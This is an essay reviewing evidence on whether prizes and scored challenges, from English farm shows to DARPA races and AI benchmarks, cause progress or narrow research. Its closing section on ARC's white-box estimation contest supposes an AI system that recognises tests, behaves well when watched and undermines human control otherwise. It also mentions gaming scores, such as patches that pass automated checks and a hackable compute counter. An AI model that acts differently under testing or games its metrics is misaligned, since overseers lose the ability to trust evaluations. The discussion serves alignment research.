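Driverless cars, AI pilots and automatic patching all improved after DARPA set contests for them, but some of that progress might have happened anyway. Estimating how much requires a comparison, such as with a similar technology that had no contest or a similar team that just missed the funding. DARPA's own accounts of its programs include no such comparisons. Economists have found usable ones elsewhere, including in English farm shows and Air Force grants. The claim that challenges narrowed research also needs comparisons, but so far it rests mostly on histories of how AI researchers judge each other's work.

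### Would it have happened anyway?

Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, cites a list of about 200 prizes, and sponsors had paid out all but a handful. Those payouts alone don't show that the prizes caused the inventions, because a sponsor may well choose a goal that other investors also find promising. When the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for a better way to sequence human genomes, several firms were already investing in one. The foundation canceled the prize in 2013 because the industry had moved ahead without it.

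A prize can be worth the money even if it only speeds up progress that would have happened anyway. Williams cites estimates for a promise to buy a malaria vaccine for poor countries once somebody develops it. If the promise brought development and use forward by ten years, it would cost about $23 per year of healthy life saved. If it brought development forward by one year and use by two, it would still cost less than $100. The same reasoning applies to the driverless races, which probably brought driverless taxis forward by some years.

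Two historical studies in Williams's review come closer to measuring cause and effect. The Royal Agricultural Society of England announced a year ahead which kinds of farm technology it would reward at its next show, so economists could check whether patents in those areas rose when the prizes did. A study of Japan's Meiji era used a similar method.

| Competition | Scale | Associated change in patents |
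|---|---|---|
| English farm shows, 1839–1939 | 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards | 4% more when prize money doubled; 20–21% more for an additional medal |
| Japanese competitions, to 1911 | 1.2 million prizes at 8,503 competitions | About 30% more |

The English figures are for patents valuable enough that their owners paid to renew them. They suggest that money mattered less than recognition. If the relationship held for larger sums, a tenfold increase in prize money would go with only about 14% more patents:

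*1.04^(log₂ 10) ≈ 1.14*

That is less than the effect of one medal. This is consistent with the AlphaDogfight Trials, which attracted eight capable teams without prize money.

However, patents are a proxy for invention, and a rise in one area can hide a fall in another. If an engineer stops working on plows to compete for a threshing machine prize, patents for threshers go up and the prize looks successful, although the engineer has only changed subjects. Counting results only in the targeted area doesn't distinguish new effort from diverted effort, so the same figures could support both the claim that challenges cause progress and the claim that they narrow research.

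Field experiments avoid some of these problems by assigning people at random. In one, more than 500 programmers spent ten days on a NASA problem through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. The experiment tested what happened when programmers could choose between competing and working in teams. Its results could help an agency design a contest, but it didn't test whether holding a contest was better than holding none.

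A team can also win a prize without producing something people use. In 1992, a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical grounds the next year, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. Sales fell short, and the utilities kept the money. The refrigerator prize shows that a sponsor can make at least part of a prize depend on later use. DARPA's races had no comparable market test, and one would have been hard to apply because nobody could have sold a driverless car in 2007.

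*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) is a case study of a $10 million prize for a highly efficient car. It compares the contest's objectives, design and performance with what economic theory and government policy assumed about prizes. In theory, a prize is mainly a payment for a result that the sponsor can define in advance. In practice, the result was complicated to define, competitors had incentives besides the money, and running the contest took a lot of work that theorists had overlooked. Burstein and Murray (2014) conclude in *Governing Innovation Prizes* that a prize is better understood as a way to organize many people's work while the sponsor is still uncertain what is possible. This describes the driverless races well, since DARPA added traffic only after vehicles had completed the desert course. But a case study of one contest can't show how much innovation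 would have occurred without it.

The evidence has improved slowly. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found little quantitative evidence on how prizes affect innovation, even though the total value of large prizes had grown exponentially since 1970. Challenge Works (2026) describes the causal evidence as "still emerging", partly because sponsors tailor each prize to its problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. Challenge Works organizes prizes, so it would have a strong incentive to cite better evidence if it existed.

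### Who should write the specification?

The best causal evidence on government challenges concerns how narrowly an agency should define a problem. Starting in 2018, the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition at the same time in a research program for small businesses. Conventional topics specified a product, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Open topics let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

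Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, the scores determined a ranking, and the Air Force funded proposals above a cutoff. Firms on either side of the cutoff should be much alike, so

*effect of an award ≈ average outcome just above the cutoff − average outcome just below it*

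The main sample covers 2,283 firms that had never won an award from the program before.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the program | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
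| Another award from the same program | No effect | More likely |

Conventional awards mostly helped firms win more awards. The open competition attracted younger firms, but this doesn't explain the difference, since open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional topics. Among conventional topics, winners patented more when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues think the open competition worked partly because firms could offer technology that the military didn't know about.

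The result is evidence against specifying a product in great detail, but less clearly against challenge problems. DARPA's desert race set a goal and left the method to the entrants, so it was more open than a request for a coating. Products from the open competition also faced a demanding test, because military buyers and investors later decided which ones were worth paying for. A method for detecting misaligned goals may have no such buyer. If its developers published it and never sold anything, it would look like a failure by most of these measures, however useful it was.

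There is less evidence on DARPA's own model of powerful, short-term program managers. In a 2019 essay, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues argue that it suits young technologies with room to improve quickly, especially where other funders and markets work poorly. This theory is reasonable, but the essay doesn't measure the model's effect. In a 2020 *Nature Energy* paper, Anna Goldstein and colleagues studied ARPA-E, a civilian agency that copied the model for energy research. The 25 start-ups it funded in 2010 later patented more than rejected applicants and other comparable companies. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups. The agency had tried to pick the best applicants, so some of the start-ups' advantage probably existed before the funding.

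### Three claims about narrowing

The complaint that challenges narrow research combines three claims, and evidence for one of them doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies choose only problems they can score | Ideas that agencies turned down, and their reasons | DARPA makes managers name a test in advance, but it has also funded work without a common score |
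| Researchers pursue the score at the expense of the goal | A separate measure of the goal | Experts rejected many software patches that had passed the AI Cyber Challenge's automatic checks |
| People and money leave harder questions | Papers, budgets and careers, compared with those of similar researchers outside the challenges | Counts of papers by technique, but not by how much they contribute to alignment |

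There is good evidence that agencies prefer problems they can score, but the original claim about them is too strong. DARPA dropped the common problems from its explanation program and kept funding the teams, and AI Forge's list has no scores. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the preference to DARPA's speech program. In 1985, its manager, Allen Sears, had a small budget and wanted to show quickly what the agency got for its money, so he proposed a competition on recordings that the entrants had not seen. It is still unknown how many good but unscorable ideas DARPA has rejected, because rejected ideas leave few public traces.

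The patch review is strong evidence that a system can score well without achieving the goal the score is meant to measure. It is weaker evidence that competition widens this gap, since the two agents whose patches the experts reviewed had not competed. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) gives an example of how a score can rise without a matching gain in ability. A dataset commonly used to train language models included examples from GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, so a model could score well because its training data contained the answers.

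Yet the damage can be smaller than critics expect. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, became the main test for image recognition in the 2010s. Statisticians would have kept the test images private, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most criticisms of such tests but still concludes that they drove real progress.

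### How a score can widen a field

A shared test can expose a weak method that its inventors believed in. Orr and Kang describe an early case from the 1960s, two decades before DARPA's speech tests. Researchers at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then stored the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy identified only 19.6% of these characters correctly. Random guessing among 36 characters would get about 3% right, so the method worked to some extent, and the new handwriting may have been harder to read. But without shared data, nobody could have seen how much the original figure depended on the inventors' own examples.

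A scored competition can also win acceptance for an unfashionable idea. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA's first speech competition in 1987 had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's system used rules written by experts, while BBN's used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled which approach was better. BBN's system won narrowly, and the next year, against five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively.

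Many researchers similarly looked down on neural networks, as the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). They changed their minds only when a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a test that everyone understood, by a wide margin. Critics of benchmarks often overlook these cases, in which expert opinion narrowed research and a benchmark score helped to change that opinion.

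### How it can narrow one afterwards

Koch and Peterson argue that the field then became an "epistemic monoculture", productive but committed to the single approach of building ever-larger neural networks. They attribute this partly to career incentives. Once journals and conferences expect a paper to beat the best existing score, the safest project is a small improvement to the current best method. A new approach will probably score worse at first, even if it could eventually do better.

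They point to a change in what papers report. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. A method that learned from few examples could stand out there even if its final accuracy was ordinary. Tables that list only final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs, so efficiency became harder to notice and less rewarding to work on. The same happened to ease of explanation, which matters more for safety.

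Koch and Peterson's estimates of publication rates for machine-learning techniques from 1993 to 2018 suggest that research narrowed. Research on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013, while research on the alternatives stayed roughly flat. This isn't evidence that researchers abandoned the alternatives. If a technique gets 500 papers a year while its field grows from 5,000 to 20,000 papers a year, its share falls from 10% to 2.5% without anyone leaving. Newcomers may have chosen neural networks, which was sensible for many of them because the networks worked better.

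Benchmarks were only one cause of neural networks' success. The networks also benefited from graphics chips and huge collections of data, and companies such as Google and Facebook had both. A later version of the argument, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes how benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were unusually good at. Because the networks were hard to understand, other researchers found it difficult to judge them by anything except their scores.

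*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) gives the best-developed defense of the common task method. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, attributes AI's rapid progress to three habits that together let a good idea spread within days: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun immediately, and competing on public challenges. Challenges had already brought large gains in recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices with several older technologies, so on this view scoring doesn't inherently favor neural networks.

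Donoho's argument rests on a loose comparison. Fields that share everything do seem to move faster, but sharing is easiest where the data are digital and an experiment takes minutes, and those conditions may also make progress easier. The method also fits AI alignment poorly, because researchers have no labeled set of misaligned systems to share.

One of Donoho's own points supports the critics. He believes that a different design, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012. Nobody entered such a design, so attention and investment went to neural networks. If he is right, the mix of designs entered in a single contest helped to set the direction of AI research for a decade and may have deprived the field of a more understandable technology. This claim is hard to check because the alternative's performance became known only later, and nobody knows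 whether it would have kept improving as neural networks did.

### Did people and money leave alignment?

For AI safety, the most serious charge is that challenges drew researchers away from alignment, but the evidence for it is poor. A count of papers by technique doesn't show whether any of the researchers would otherwise have worked on alignment. The timing also counts against a large effect, because there were very few alignment researchers to draw away when DARPA held its speech tests in 1987 and its driverless races from 2004 to 2007.

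Alignment research grew mostly on private and philanthropic money, and researchers with this funding didn't have to satisfy DARPA program managers. AI companies hired their own safety teams, and charitable funders supported nonprofits and university groups. Even the National Science Foundation's 2023 program on safe learning systems got part of its budget from Open Philanthropy.

By then, government money had become a small part of AI research funding. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Companies have also taken over much of the scoring. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the tests that companies highlight when they release a model, and concludes that they work more as flexible marketing stories than as standard measurements. Many are presented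 as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test mathematics and science. If scores are now drawing people away from alignment, companies are probably more responsible than DARPA.

DARPA's influence may have been less direct. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the agency with the authority and resources to make the common task method the norm in AI. If that norm favored powerful systems that nobody can explain, DARPA helped make alignment harder, even if it drew no researchers away from the problem. The link is plausible, but it depends on decades of decisions by other people, and cheap computing might have led to the same systems anyway.

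An agency can also neglect a subject without drawing anyone away from it. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that companies will fix the failures that annoy customers but underinvest in costly research with no immediate return, such as understanding how new abilities emerge in AI models. DARPA could have funded some of that research with the money it spent on dogfights. It is fair to criticize the agency's priorities on those grounds, but the criticism would apply equally if DARPA had spent the money on aircraft research that involved no scored challenge.

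Better evidence is possible. An agency could use its records as Howell and colleagues used the Air Force's, and follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly lost a place in a challenge program. The measure of diversion would be

*diversion = fall in alignment work among winners − fall among narrow losers*

Suppose alignment makes up 10% of both groups' papers before the program, then falls to 6% among the winners and 9% among the losers. The program would have diverted about three percentage points of the winners' work away from alignment. This comparison would miss people who switched subjects to apply, and someone would have to decide which papers count as alignment, but it would still be far more informative than a count for the whole field.

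### Vague goals fail too

In the 1960s, before DARPA adopted scored problems, its computing office gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions, following the motto "Fund people, not projects!" The first was $2.2 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. The same researchers helped plan what the agency would fund next.

As a result, researchers spent decades making promises that nobody could check. Koch and Peterson, drawing partly on Roland's history, describe program managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched for signs of nervousness when researchers presented it. The researchers had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass each other in front of the managers. In the 1980s, investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that reason from rules typed in by hand. One of these programs diagnosed a man with a disease of the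 female reproductive system because it had no rule to exclude this. When the technology failed to meet expectations, funding and jobs disappeared across the field.

This history is a good argument against funding research without evaluation, but a weaker one against funding open questions. DARPA's early grants went to a small circle of laboratories, and Edward Feigenbaum, an expert-systems pioneer who belonged to that circle, said outsiders saw it as political. An agency could fund open questions more widely and still have independent experts review the results. Kraprayoon cites a former National Science Foundation scheme of small, fast grants for exploratory work, in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how much the scheme added.

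Relying on theory can also narrow research, because a theorem can be as much of a proxy as a benchmark score. In a 2017 awards speech, two researchers compared work on neural networks to alchemy because so little of it had a mathematical explanation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that theorists who stick to methods they can analyze and ignore methods that work better are like the man in the old joke who looks for his lost keys under a street light because he can see there. *Position* (2026) similarly criticizes the field for judging work either by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealized settings.

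### A contest about random networks

The most hopeful defense of formal problems is that a good one can make a hard question approachable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, is testing this idea with a contest that has no government sponsor. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) ask entrants to predict a neural network's average output from its weights. The later rounds will have at least $100,000 in prizes.

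In the opening setup, each network takes 256 numbers and passes them through eight layers of 256 ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. If *W₁* to *W₈* are the tables of weights for the eight layers, the output is

*M(x) = ReLU(W₈ … ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)))*

The organizers draw all of the roughly 524,000 weights at random, so the network is untrained. An entrant's algorithm receives the weights and must estimate the average of *M(x)* when the inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm with the smallest average squared error wins, subject to a limit on computation.

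The obvious approach is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. This is a black-box method, because it ignores how the network works. A white-box method calculates the average from the weights. A single neuron in the first layer shows the difference. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its total *z* follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation *σ* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its average output is

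*E[ReLU(z)] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ*

The formula gives the exact answer in one step. Sampling gives an answer with a typical error of about *0.58σ/√N* after *N* runs, so getting within 1% would take about 21,000 runs.

The next layer is harder because its neurons add up outputs that are never negative and that partly depend on one another, so their totals no longer follow an exact normal distribution. In a wide network the totals are still close to normal, as sums of many small contributions usually are. An algorithm can treat them as normal and continue, but it must track how the neurons vary together, and errors carry over from layer to layer. Hilton and colleagues report that their white-box methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

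This work is relevant to alignment because ARC would eventually like to find out whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situations. A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in any number of test runs, but a calculation from its weights gives it no test to recognize. ARC hopes to start with good methods for random networks and then adapt them at each step of training, until they work on the trained network.

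A winning entry would leave most of this plan unproved. A shortcut that relies on random weights could stop working on trained networks, because training gives the weights structure. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that good white-box estimates are difficult even for tiny trained networks, and one set of examples they cite has fewer than 1,500 parameters. The contest's networks are hundreds of times larger, but their random weights make them easier to analyze in this respect.

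An accurate average can also miss the rare behavior that matters most. Suppose that a network outputs 1 when it would undermine human control and 0 otherwise, and that it outputs 1 for one input in a million. Its true average is 0.000001. An algorithm that always answers 0 has a squared error of

*(0.000001 − 0)² = 10⁻¹²*

This answer scores very well by the contest's measure, although it misses every dangerous case. A useful method would need to be accurate relative to the size of the risk. Someone would also have to define "undermine human control" as a number the network can output and describe the situations the system will meet, neither of which resembles a set of independent random inputs.

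The contest has its own Goodhart problem. Hilton and colleagues warn that the software that counts an entry's computation is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the count in memory, and make entrants responsible for not cheating. Entrants may also use any method, including sampling, so the best score might not come from a better understanding of networks. ARC partly addresses this by offering a separate prize for its favorite algorithmic idea, which people will judge from a written report.

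ARC welcomes entries written by language models and gives their growing ability as one reason for holding the contest, since models can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score. Using models this way is sensible, but it gives researchers a new reason to prefer questions they can score. Hilton and colleagues aren't sure they will learn anything general from strong entries produced mostly by a model.

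Still, the contest is a better test of a research plan than many vague proposals are, because it can produce evidence against the plan. If no white-box method can beat sampling on deep random networks, ARC's route to trained ones will look much less promising, and ARC will have learned this with little effort. Success will be harder to interpret, because entrants could keep lowering the error on random networks for years, much as verification researchers kept returning to the same small collision-avoidance networks. A method that still beat sampling after training had begun would be much stronger evidence that solving the formal problem helps with understanding trained networks.
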